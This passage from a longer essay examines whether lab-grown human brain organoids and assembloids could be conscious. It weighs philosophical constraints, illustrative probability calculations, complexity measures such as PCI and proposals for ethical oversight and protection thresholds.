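Croxford and Bayne give one such reason, which is that a brain's wiring depends on its use. One of their examples is cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. People born with cataracts in both eyes who don't have them removed until after the age of ten have permanently blurred vision and trouble seeing shapes. But people who develop cataracts as adults see normally as soon as surgeons remove them, even decades later.

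The operation clears the eye in both groups, so the difference must lie mainly in the brain. Genes guide the visual nerve fibres to roughly the right places, and activity then refines the connections. Neighbouring points on the retina usually receive similar light, so the neurons that carry their signals tend to fire together. Synapses that are active at the same time as the cell they contact grow stronger, while others weaken or disappear. A dense cataract lets light through but blurs the pattern this process depends on. Later in childhood the connections become much harder to change. In someone who develops cataracts as an adult, the connections were refined long before the cataracts appeared.

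Healthy neurons with working synapses can still lack an organisation that only experience provides. An organoid is more deprived than a child with cataracts because it receives no patterned input from any sense.

However, the children do see something after the operation, even though they have difficulty with sharpness and shape, and they were conscious all along. The cataract evidence is therefore much better support for a claim about which experiences a brain can have than for a claim about whether it can have any. Croxford and Bayne have to extrapolate from the loss of one sense to the absence of every sense and of a body, and nobody has observed a human brain in that condition.

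Wood and colleagues argue the opposite in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*. They say that organoids already begin to form networks without any input, because their cells carry out the same genetic programme that leads to consciousness in a fetus. Biologists once doubted that human brain development could happen outside an embryo, but it does in organoids. Wood and colleagues conclude that sceptics should have to explain why consciousness, of all the brain's functions, would not appear as organoids mature.

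The cataract evidence provides part of an explanation. The genetic programme evolved in animals with bodies, and some of its steps seem to rely on signals from the body. Similarly, a child's genes make it possible to learn English, but no child learns it without hearing or seeing it. Consciousness may not depend on outside input in this way, but organoids' ability to carry out the early steps of the programme doesn't show that they can complete it.

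### Dreams, hallucinations and electrodes

Dreaming is an objection to the embodiment constraint, because dreamers are conscious with very little sensory input and hardly move. People who hallucinate see things that aren't there. Surgeons can also produce experiences by stimulating the cortex directly. For example, a current applied to the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, can change how a face looks to the patient.

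Croxford and Bayne reply that all these brains have a long history of sensing and acting. A brain that learned to see through its eyes may go on producing images without them. They add that we have no evidence that stimulating a piece of the face area in a dish would produce any experience.

If they are right, what people dream or feel under stimulation should depend on their past, and to a large extent it does. People blind from birth generally don't see in their dreams, while people who lose their sight as adults usually still dream in images. In 2008, Maurice Ptito and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the visual cortex of blind people who read Braille, and some of them felt touches on their fingers. The same region seems to contribute to different experiences depending on how a person has used it.

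But the brain may also supply some content itself. In 2000, Peter Brugger and colleagues described a woman born without forearms or legs who had vivid sensations of having them. She had never felt or moved those limbs, so the sensations may have come from wiring she was born with, or from watching other people. Unlike an organoid, though, she had the rest of a body.

Croxford and Bayne's reply therefore rebuts the counterexamples, but it doesn't establish the constraint. Everyone who has reported a dream or a phantom limb has had a history, so these reports can't show what a brain without a history would experience.

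### Who or what reads the signal?

The representationalist constraint is that only systems with representations can be conscious. A representation is a state that stands for something, as a blue line on a map stands for a river. Croxford and Bayne point out that rival theories share this constraint. In Lamme's theory, feedback combines representations. In global workspace theory, the workspace broadcasts them, and in Merker's theory, the midbrain integrates them. Higher-order theories require representations of mental states.

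Croxford and Bayne conclude that a representation needs a consumer as well as a producer. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", and a branch knocking in the wind might tap out Morse code, but neither means anything unless something treats it as a message. Croxford and Bayne doubt that an isolated organoid contains such a consumer.

```
Animal:     touch on paw ---> neuron fires ---> other neurons ---> paw withdraws

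Organoid:                     neuron fires ---> other neurons fire
```

The animal's response works well only if something really touched its paw, so the signal behind it can be right or wrong. Nothing in the organoid goes better or worse depending on whether a spike matches some fact about the world. The organoid's neurons respond to one another, which could be described as each neuron consuming the signals of the last, but this isn't enough for representation, since dominoes falling in a row also respond to one another without representing anything.

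Dreams and hallucinations don't count against this constraint. A hallucination is still a representation, though a false one. When someone dreams of a face, other parts of the brain use the signal from the face area, for example to produce fear or recognition, even though the muscles don't move. The same is true when a surgeon stimulates the face area of an awake patient. Neurons in an isolated piece of that area might fire in the same way, but nothing would use their activity as a sign of a face.

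Croxford and Bayne reject the objection that an organoid inherits representations through its human genes. The human cortex contains a map of the body, in which neighbouring patches respond to touch on neighbouring parts of the skin. According to the objection, an organoid that grew a similar map might represent a body it doesn't have, much as an amputee's brain can represent a missing limb. Croxford and Bayne reply that genes lay out only a rough version of the map, which needs signals from the body to mature. They add that a 3D-printed plastic copy of the layout wouldn't represent anything.

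The plastic model shows that the right shape isn't enough, though the comparison is slightly unfair because an organoid's neurons affect one another and the model's parts don't.

The constraint applies less strongly to theories that don't define consciousness by representation. Croxford and Bayne acknowledge that integrated information theory, quantum theories and dualism (the view that mind and matter are separate) all allow for conscious organoids. Some philosophers also doubt that every experience represents something. A vague feeling of gloom, for instance, may not be about anything.

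### Ready for experience

Kosik argues that an organoid may be equipped to process experience but has none to process. In Live Science's *'We can't answer these questions'* he describes it as a vehicle that could encode information if any arrived, but it has no eyes, ears, nose or mouth to receive it. He calls this idea "just a hypothesis". In his article he denies that an organoid is an island of awareness, because "there is nothing to be aware of". He thinks consciousness requires a distinction between inside and outside, which a system acquires by having a body and acting.

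Some of the evidence that organoids are prepared in this way comes from *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, a study of firing sequences by Van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues, including Kosik. The researchers picked out the "backbone" neurons, which fired at least twice in every burst. These made up 28% of the neurons on average across eight human organoids, and their order of firing stayed consistent for hours. The remaining neurons were much more variable. Neurons chosen because they fire in every burst will tend to look regular, so the researchers also shuffled the spikes, keeping each neuron's average rate and the network's overall rate, and found that this destroyed the sequences.

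The sequences also depended on synapses. When the researchers blocked the main receptors for excitatory transmission, the bursts and the sequences disappeared. Blocking inhibition made bursts more frequent and brought a larger share of the neurons into the backbone, so inhibition seems to keep part of the network flexible.

In young mice, sequences of this kind appear in the hippocampus before the animals have explored beyond the nest. They resemble the sequences that neurons later produce as the mouse runs along a track. Van der Molen and colleagues connect their findings with this phenomenon, known as preplay. According to *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture*, the neuroscientist György Buzsáki takes a similar view of the brain in general. He holds that the brain starts with organised activity of its own, which limits how it can act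 and perceive, and that sensations don't build its circuits.

This weakens the claim that a brain needs input to become organised, but it doesn't show that organoids represent anything. A sequence in a mouse's hippocampus represents a route only once the mouse runs it and its brain uses the sequence. If the organoid's sequences are similar, they support Kosik's description of a system that is ready for experience but empty. They are also compatible with the cataract evidence, because a brain can start out roughly organised and still need input to refine that organisation.

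Kosik also has to assume that nothing inside the organoid could be the content of an experience, which is harder to defend. He himself asks whether consciousness can exist without content. Some experienced meditators describe moments of being aware without being aware of anything, and integrated information theory allows for an experience of empty space in a nearly silent brain. The meditators' reports come from memory, silence or calm might itself count as content, and the meditators' brains have histories. Still, if the reports are accurate, an experience doesn't need an object in the outside world.

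Lavazza (2020), in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, suggests that future organoids might be able to feel basic sensations such as pain. An organoid without sensory nerves can't detect an injury, but people with phantom limbs feel pain in a missing hand. A lack of input wouldn't by itself prevent an organoid's internal activity from feeling like something, though it would prevent the organoid from perceiving the dish.

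### Is it the brain that is conscious?

A more radical objection is that brains aren't conscious, and only whole animals are. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accuse many of their colleagues of a "mereological fallacy", the mistake of giving a part a property that only the whole can have. An aeroplane flies, but its engines don't. Similarly, Bennett and Hacker argue in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006) that a student wakes up and notices the lecture, but the student's brain does neither.

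They mean that "the brain is conscious" makes no sense, not that it is false. We learn to use words like "conscious" and "sees" for creatures that can look, flinch or come closer, and a brain can't do any of these things. An animal may be conscious without showing it at the moment, but it has to be the kind of thing that could show it. On this view, no experiment could reveal that the brain itself is conscious, because experiments show only that certain brain states accompany consciousness in an animal.

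John Searle held that consciousness is a property of the brain, and that a person is an embodied brain. Bennett and Hacker replied that Searle would then weigh three pounds and be seven inches tall. *Do Brains Think?* adds that Searle looks for what is causally sufficient for consciousness, while Bennett and Hacker look for what is causally necessary. Finding the right circuits in an organoid would show that it is conscious only if those circuits are sufficient for consciousness, not if they merely enable an animal to be conscious.

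Matthew Owen, the philosopher who led the 2023 paper on organoids and theories of consciousness, gives a version of the argument that depends less on how we use words. In *Cerebral Organoids: Conscious Subjects or Zombies?* (2020), he imagines seeing someone's legs make running movements. Normally we can infer that the person intends to run, but if severed legs made the same movements, that inference would no longer be safe. Scientists have likewise linked brain activity to experience only in brains that belong to whole organisms, so the same activity in an organoid might not indicate experience.

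Owen also argues that an experience needs a subject to have it. Researchers studying human brains know there is a subject before they look for the matching brain activity. With an organoid, they have the activity first and no independent reason to think there is a subject. He concludes in Undark's *Why Lab-Grown Brain Cells Might Never Become Conscious* that organoids could never be conscious if they aren't subjects.

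The conclusion follows, but the argument doesn't establish that organoids aren't subjects. An organoid isn't part of a larger animal, so the comparison with an engine or a severed leg is inexact. *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey* observes that the organoid is the whole being. Someone who attributes consciousness to it therefore isn't mistaking a part for a whole. Bennett and Hacker could still object that an organoid doesn't behave, and that calling it conscious is like attributing thought to an oyster, one of their own examples. But that objection relies entirely on the requirement for behaviour, not on the distinction between parts and wholes.

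Thought experiments about a brain in a vat challenge that requirement. In one version, surgeons remove a woman's brain, keep it alive and connect its nerves to a computer that supplies the signals her body used to send. If the computer sent the signals of a burn, would it hurt? Anyone facing this operation would want to know, and the question seems to make sense. If it would hurt, a brain can have experiences outside an animal. Bennett and Hacker could say that the woman has survived as a very reduced human being, but then something made of little more than a brain can be a subject.

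The brain-in-a-vat thought experiment offers less support for the idea that an isolated organoid could be conscious. Thompson and Cosmelli argue that any vat that kept a brain working normally would have to do so much of what a body does that it would amount to a substitute body. Kosik adds that a brain in a vat at least remembers having a body. The thought experiment is therefore a good reply to the claim that only whole animals can be conscious, but it doesn't refute the embodiment constraint.

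### If the wiring became perfect

"Perfect wiring" in an organoid could mean the circuits that genes alone can produce, or it could mean the circuits of an adult brain, including all the changes from years of seeing, moving and remembering.

Most of the objections would still apply to an organoid that had only the circuits genes can produce. It would have no history, its signals would have no established use, and Kosik could still ask what it was aware of. These objections would not prove that it had no experience, particularly if some sensations can occur without learning and without being about anything.

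A copy of an adult brain is more revealing. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact physical copy of him. Davidson thought the copy would have no thoughts, because it had never encountered the things its words seemed to be about. Fred Dretske accepted that it would have no experiences either. But if the copy broke its leg, its brain would respond exactly as Davidson's would have, and it is hard to believe that the copy would feel nothing just because it had no history.

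If that is right, history matters because of what it does to a brain, and a brain that reached the same state in some other way wouldn't need it. The embodiment constraint would not exclude a perfect copy. The copy's parts would use one another's signals, as the parts of a dreaming brain do, so the representationalist constraint wouldn't exclude it either, unless representation itself requires a history. Kosik's objection would also fail, because the copy would have apparent memories to dream about.

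Two objections to organoid consciousness would remain even if an organoid were wired exactly like a brain. If experience is an interaction with the world, the organoid couldn't perceive anything while it remained isolated. And if only animals can be conscious, improving its circuits would make no difference. These two objections depend more than the others on disputed philosophy, and the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment counts against both.

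Croxford and Bayne admit that a brain without a history might conceivably be conscious, and they exempt organoids in animals or attached to robots from their embodiment constraint. The constraint is more convincing as a prediction about the isolated organoids that researchers can grow, because nobody knows how to give tissue the wiring of an adult brain except by letting it develop in a body.

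## What follows if organoids lack the circuits, and how could one check?

If consciousness requires loops between brain regions, a guided cortical organoid isn't conscious, because it has only one region. If researchers fuse it with a thalamic organoid and loops form between the two, that reason no longer applies. The resulting assembloid still might not be conscious, since consciousness may have other requirements.

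The inference also needs positive evidence that the structure is absent. An unguided organoid may contain several regions, and a loop between them might exist even though nobody has demonstrated one. So even if the theory is certain, we can conclude only that such an organoid probably isn't conscious.

A judgment that organoids lack the necessary circuits can also go out of date. In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to oversee this research. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) calls consciousness in current organoids unlikely, partly because they lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that it seems to need in mammals. Cortical organoids do lack these connections, but Hoppe, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain organoid code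 of conduct*, had already described assembloids, made by fusing thalamic and cortical organoids, with connections in both directions. The conference's other reasons, such as the lack of senses and of any means of acting, still apply to these assembloids in a dish, but not to tissue grafted into a rat.

Hoppe and colleagues also quote a 2021 panel of the US National Academies, which thought it "extremely unlikely" that organoids would have awareness or feel pain in the foreseeable future. The panel wrote before researchers reported the four-part pain pathway and the mice with a mostly human cortex. It may still be right about isolated organoids, but anyone who cites it should say which tissue they mean.

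### An example with made-up weights

Someone who is unsure which theory of consciousness is true can still combine the theories' verdicts. Let $w_i$ be the probability that theory family $i$ is correct, and $c_i$ the chance that the tissue meets that family's condition. If exactly one family is correct, and meeting its condition is enough for consciousness, the probability that the tissue is conscious is

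$$P = \sum_i w_i\,c_i$$

If the conditions are only necessary, $P$ is an upper limit. The numbers below are purely illustrative and compare a single cortical organoid with an assembloid that has loops between thalamus and cortex, both isolated in a dish.

| What consciousness requires | Weight | Organoid meets it | Adds | Assembloid meets it | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any local feedback | 5% | 80% | 4.0% | 80% | 4.0% |
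| Organised loops between regions | 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 10% | 5.0% |
| A body and a history | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Something other than synaptic circuits | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **5.0%** | | **9.5%** |

The chance in the second row rises only to 10% because most theories in that family require more than an anatomical loop. Global workspace theory, for example, also requires signals to compete and the winning signal to be broadcast.

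For the single organoid, four fifths of the total comes from a family that has only 5% of the weight. Moving another 5% of weight to that family from the second row would raise the total from 5% to about 9%, while moving its original 5% to the second row would lower the total to about 1%. Doubling the chance that the organoid has organised loops would add only half a percentage point. So two people who agree on every fact about the organoid can reach totals that differ by a factor of nine because they disagree about one unpopular theory. The evidence from children's disconnected hemispheres, which have plenty of local feedback but show sleep-like activity, is therefore very relevant to organoids, even though the tissue is very different.

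For the assembloid, the second family contributes slightly more than half of the total, and what its loops do becomes much more important.

The calculation shows where people disagree, but it doesn't determine how much weight each theory should get. Highfield reports that Goodale and Owen's sceptical paper on grand theories had the working title "All Theories of Consciousness Are Bullshit". If that is even roughly right, one should reserve some weight for theories that nobody has thought of yet, and it's hard to say what chance an organoid has of meeting an unknown condition. The totals also give the probability of any experience, however slight. The probability that an organoid suffers must be lower, unless every experience is unpleasant.

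### Will consciousness come with maturity?

The small number for organised loops might rise. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* argues that consciousness may well appear as a natural result of an organoid's development. Wood and colleagues were responding to what looked like a settled view. They cite a 2023 survey of organoid scientists, which concluded that the field did not yet consider the possibility relevant, and a similar judgement by the German National Academy of Sciences.

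Their argument begins with heart organoids. When researchers steer stem cells towards heart tissue, the cells arrange themselves into something like a heart, which starts to beat once the tissue is mature enough. On this view, scientists who improve a brain organoid's nutrients or scaffold only remove obstacles to its growth. The cells already have the capacity for consciousness, which will develop unless something prevents it, so the burden of proof falls on sceptics.

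Wood and colleagues add that scepticism is awkward to defend when researchers justify their work by saying that organoids faithfully reproduce human brain development, since consciousness normally appears partway through that development. Consciousness could also appear in organoids soon, because their gene activity can match that of a fetal brain up to 24 weeks after conception, close to when thalamic fibres connect with the cortex. They limit the argument to unguided organoids and assembloids, since an organoid with one region may lack the necessary integration. They also accept that even mature networks might be "empty houses", with the right activity but no experience.

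The comparison with the heart is of limited help. Heart tissue beats early because beating takes very little structure, and even a single heart muscle cell can beat in a dish. Pumping blood takes chambers and valves in the right places, so a ball of tissue can beat without pumping anything. Consciousness might need very little structure, like beating, or a specific arrangement of parts, like pumping, and we can't tell which from the fact that organoids develop by themselves.

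The charge of inconsistency isn't very strong either, because a model can be accurate in one respect and not in another. An organoid can show how a virus kills dividing cells without reproducing everything those cells would later build. Gene activity is also a poor guide to wiring, since a cortical organoid whose gene activity matches that of a 24-week fetus still has no thalamus.

It is fair to demand an explanation from people who say that organoids will *never* be conscious, because they are making a bold prediction about technology that doesn't exist yet. It is less fair to demand one from people who say that today's organoids aren't conscious, because they can point to specific things that are missing. If neither side can meet the burden of proof, we should be uncertain, no matter which side bears it.

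Sceptics can also explain why development might stop short. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* compares organoids with brains that researchers might one day revive after death. Such a brain developed with senses and a body, so it might regain consciousness even without further input. An organoid has never had the sensory input and movement that shape a brain, and the paper concludes that it can't be conscious unless researchers provide them. Without them, it might develop into a form unlike any human brain, and it is unclear whether that form could be conscious.

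Evidence from early cataracts supports the claim that development can stall without input, but it doesn't show that organoids can't be conscious. It concerns which experiences a brain can have, not whether it can have any. The argument from missing input also stops applying as researchers supply that input. They already give organoids patterned stimulation, and an organoid grafted into a rat receives signals from the animal's whiskers.

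### Measuring complexity in a dish

Because the theories disagree so much, a measurement that didn't depend on choosing between them would be valuable. *‘Consciousnessoids’* and Hoppe and colleagues both suggest adapting the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which is high when a pulse affects many parts of a brain in different ways. An organoid is too small for the magnetic coil and scalp electrodes used in patients, but an electrode array can replace both. One electrode sends a small electrical pulse into the tissue, the others record spikes from nearby neurons, and software scores the responses much as it does in patients.

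Researchers already do something similar in animals. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* describes a version of the index that uses spikes recorded by electrodes inside the brain instead of the EEG.

Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, tried the method on simpler tissue. They took cortical neurons from rat embryos, separated them and let them reconnect on a flat grid of electrodes 0.2 millimetres apart. After five to seven weeks, they delivered 120 pulses to each of two sites in each culture, one every five seconds, and recorded the spikes that followed in steps of 5 milliseconds.

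Cultures like these fire in slow, synchronised bursts that resemble the waves of deep sleep. The researchers therefore repeated the test after adding carbachol, a drug that mimics one of the chemicals that keep the cortex responsive during waking. In nine experiments, the drug made spontaneous activity much more complex but raised PCI only moderately. Similar changes of state raise PCI more in intact brains and slices of cortex, where the neurons keep their natural arrangement.

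Colombi and colleagues suggest that complex responses need the right circuit architecture as well as the right chemistry. If so, PCI detects something that an active local network (level 2 of the scale) doesn't provide by itself, which is encouraging for its use on organoids. Measures of spontaneous activity would have been more misleading, since they rose sharply in cultures with no cortical architecture.

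The result also means a single measurement isn't enough. A cortical organoid has no brainstem to supply these chemicals, so a low score might show only that the tissue is in a sleep-like state. Researchers could add carbachol and measure again. But if an organoid could be conscious only with the drug, adding it might produce the experience the test was meant to detect.

### Why 0.31 means little in a dish

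The human cut-off of 0.31 comes from comparing people who reported an experience with people who reported none. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* gives ranges of 0.19 to 0.31 for vegetative patients and 0.32 to 0.49 for minimally conscious ones. In other studies, some vegetative patients scored above the cut-off, so the two groups' scores overlap even in humans.

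In an organoid, the score also depends on technical choices. The index divides the number of patterns in the grid by roughly the number that a random grid of the same size would contain, and this correction works badly for small grids. The sequence 0101010101010101 has 16 entries and divides into three pieces, so it scores

$$\frac{3 \times \log_2 16}{16 \times 1} = 0.75$$

That is more than twice the human cut-off, even though the sequence is extremely regular. The same alternation over 6,000 entries, the size of the grid Colombi and colleagues used, would score about 0.006. Their grid is large enough to avoid the worst of this problem, but its scores still aren't comparable with those from a human brain, where the grid is a different size and each entry reflects the activity of a whole patch of cortex.

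It would be better to build a new scale for the array. Researchers could use the same kind of electrodes and the same settings on the cortex of awake and anaesthetised rats, on slices of rat cortex and on flat cultures, then compare the scores with those of organoids. An organoid that scored like a flat culture would be less worrying than one that scored like an awake rat. A high score would show that the tissue's responses were complex, but it wouldn't show that the tissue had experiences.

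### What makes a test trustworthy?

Bayne and colleagues classify tests for consciousness by the population they apply to, their specificity (how rarely they give a false positive), their sensitivity (how rarely they miss a conscious system) and how confident we can be in those two estimates. Researchers can estimate specificity and sensitivity in humans from what people report, but they can't do so in organoids because no one already knows whether any organoid is conscious.

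Suppose the probability of consciousness starts at 5%, as in the weighted example, and a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% each. A positive result then raises the probability to 32%, and a negative result lowers it to under 1%. If the specificity is really 50%, a positive result raises it only to about 9%. A positive result could therefore be alarming or nearly meaningless, depending on the test's specificity, which nobody can measure directly.

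Bayne and colleagues consider three ways to validate a test for consciousness. One is to argue that it is a variant of a test people already accept. For example, doctors accept that a patient who follows commands is conscious, so they can also accept a brain scan that shows a patient imagining tennis when asked as evidence of consciousness. This doesn't help with organoids, because no accepted test for them exists.

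Another way is to derive the test from a theory of consciousness. But there are many rival theories, and this approach can be circular, because theorists need tests to find out whether their theory is right about unusual cases.

Bayne and colleagues prefer to approach consciousness the way people learned to measure temperature. People first judged temperature by touch, then built thermometers that mostly agreed with touch, and eventually trusted the thermometers more. Similarly, scientists could start with adults who can report their experiences, keep the tests that agree with one another, and extend them step by step to sleepers, patients, infants and animals. Each step might also change their confidence in the earlier results. Scientists following this plan would test organoids late, because organoids are further from healthy adults than any of these groups.

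The method also relies on checking independent tests against one another, but most existing tests require senses or behaviour that an organoid doesn't have, such as following a story or sniffing less deeply at a bad smell. A test of unlimited associative learning could complement PCI. To pass, an organoid would have to learn new combinations of stimuli, across a gap in time, and reverse what it learned when circumstances change. Researchers could deliver the stimuli through electrodes. The responses of Chow's three connected organoids to two signals became easier to tell apart, which is far less than this test requires.

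In November 2026, Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France proposed an experimental framework for investigating whether organoids are conscious, in a special issue of *Neuron* on organoids. Weiler (2026) reports in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* that Melloni does not believe present organoids are conscious. She thinks future ones might be, because the technology is advancing so quickly, and wants scientists to start working out how to test for consciousness now.

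Agreeing in advance on what would count as a positive result is sensible even if the first tests are poor, because scientists then can't easily explain away such a result in an organoid they need. But Dehaene is one of the main developers of global workspace theory, and people who reject that theory will have little reason to accept a negative result from a test based on it. Combining tests that different theories support would be more convincing.

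### How much evidence should trigger protection?

Researchers have to decide how to treat organoids while they wait for a good test. The main proposals differ in what they require before organoids get any protection.

Takuya Niikawa and colleagues argued in 2022 that if we aren't certain whether organoids are conscious, and treating them as unconscious might harm them, we should proceed as if they were conscious. Researchers can then ask what kinds of experience an organoid could have and whether any would be unpleasant, which Niikawa and colleagues consider a more tractable question. The rule's weakness is that any uncertainty triggers it. Some theorists think that single cells are sentient, so the rule seems to cover liver organoids too, unless one adds a minimum probability of consciousness.

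Jonathan Birch provides something like that minimum. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he asks for evidence that makes sentience a realistic possibility, and for precautions proportionate to the risk. He would count an organoid as a sentience candidate if it had a working brainstem that regulated its arousal and produced sleep-wake cycles. Croxford and Bayne also ask for evidence that gives reasonable grounds for suspicion, and they don't think an isolated organoid provides any, since it has never had a body. Birch disagrees with them mainly about whether a respectable minority theory, such as Merker's theory of the midbrain, can by itself make sentience a realistic possibility.

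The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many institutions follow, is the most permissive. Its 2021 guidelines, which still governed organoids in 2026, exempt them from specialised review. According to Wood and colleagues, the society exempts them because nothing in their biology so far points to consciousness, pain or any similar problem.

| Position | What triggers protection | An isolated organoid today |
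|---|---|---|
| Niikawa and colleagues | Uncertainty, if a mistake could cause harm | Treat it as conscious |
| Birch | Evidence of a realistic possibility | Probably no protection yet |
| Croxford and Bayne | Reasonable grounds for suspicion | No protection needed |
| ISSCR | Biological evidence of a concern | No specialised review |

The reason for the exemption is weaker for the newest assembloids than for the organoids of 2021. Participants at the Asilomar Conference heard that the society had substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years, and several doubted that it had the expertise to judge sentience. Local ethics committees can't easily make up for this, because they review one proposal at a time and may not notice when many small advances add up. China's national guidelines go further and require researchers to check several measures of consciousness against each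 other, although nobody has validated any of those measures in organoids.

Participants at the conference suggested triggers for compulsory ethical review, based on combinations of size, complexity and function. Organoids have produced rhythmic activity since at least 2019, so a rule about sustained rhythms would already apply to many of them. A trigger based on size would be no better. The conference's report puts today's organoids at one to two million neurons, which it says is about as many as a bee has, while Wood and colleagues write of tens of millions. Triggers based on structure would be easier to defend, because they can follow what theories of consciousness require. Examples are a two-way loop between thalamus and cortex, and a midbrain with working inputs and outputs.

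Koplin and Savulescu proposed a different structural threshold. They would treat an organoid as possibly conscious once its anatomy resembled that of a fetal brain at 20 weeks of gestation, the earliest point at which they think sentience is a serious possibility. A cortical organoid never reaches that stage anatomically, although some organoids already show gene activity typical of a fetal brain older than 20 weeks.

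Crossing a threshold needn't mean stopping the research. A protective measure is worth taking if

$$p \times H > C$$

where $p$ is the probability that the organoid can be harmed, $H$ is the harm the measure would prevent in that case and $C$ is its cost. If $p$ is 5%, the harm must be more than 20 times the cost. At 9.5%, it must be about 10.5 times the cost. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the formula explains why cheap precautions make sense long before a ban does.

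Most of the conditions that Koplin and Savulescu suggest for research on possibly conscious organoids are fairly easy to meet. They propose that researchers use as few organoids as they can, choose the kind with the least capacity for suffering, consider an anaesthetic if pain is possible, and avoid severe long-term suffering unless the work is critically important. Societies already allow experiments on mice under comparable rules, and hardly anyone doubts that mice are conscious. But an anaesthetic can interfere with an experiment, since it suppresses the neural activity that many researchers want to study.

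### Keeping the wiring incomplete on purpose

If consciousness requires a certain circuit, researchers could make sure that organoids never develop it. Koplin and Savulescu mention gene editing as a way to reduce an organoid's capacity for consciousness or prevent unpleasant experiences. A simpler method is to grow the organoid without a brain region that is part of the circuit.

A major advantage of this safeguard is that researchers can check it. They have no validated way to show that an assembloid feels nothing, but the viral tracing and stimulation they already use on assembloids can show whether its cortical part sends signals to its thalamic part.

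The protection is only as good as the theory behind it. Using the made-up weights again:

| What researchers leave out | Chance of consciousness | Research they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | None |
| The thalamus | 5.0% | How thalamus and cortex disturb each other in disease |
| All signalling through synapses | About 0.5% | Nearly everything about networks, including seizures and learning |

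Leaving out the thalamus roughly halves the risk, but doesn't address the possibility that local feedback is enough for consciousness. Silencing every synapse also removes most of that remaining risk, but makes the tissue useless for studying circuits. It is also hard to do with gene editing, because removing Munc18-1, the protein that neurons need to release transmitter, kills the neurons.

A reversible connection might be a better compromise. Researchers could join thalamic and cortical organoids with a bundle of axons, the way Ikeuchi's laboratory connects organoids, and keep the bundle silent except during experiments. If the loop mattered for consciousness, the tissue could be conscious for minutes rather than months. They would have to check that the connections still developed properly, since activity helps shape them.

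How much a rule against completing circuits would hinder research depends on what the research is for. Scientists can study how the Zika virus stunts the growing brain, or how a tumour responds to a drug, without any loops between regions. For epilepsy, autism and schizophrenia, they may need to study the circuit itself, and some would turn to animals instead. One reason given at the Asilomar Conference for the rapid growth of organoid research is a move away from animal experiments. The rule could partly reverse that move, and replace tissue that has a small chance of being conscious with mice that almost certainly are.
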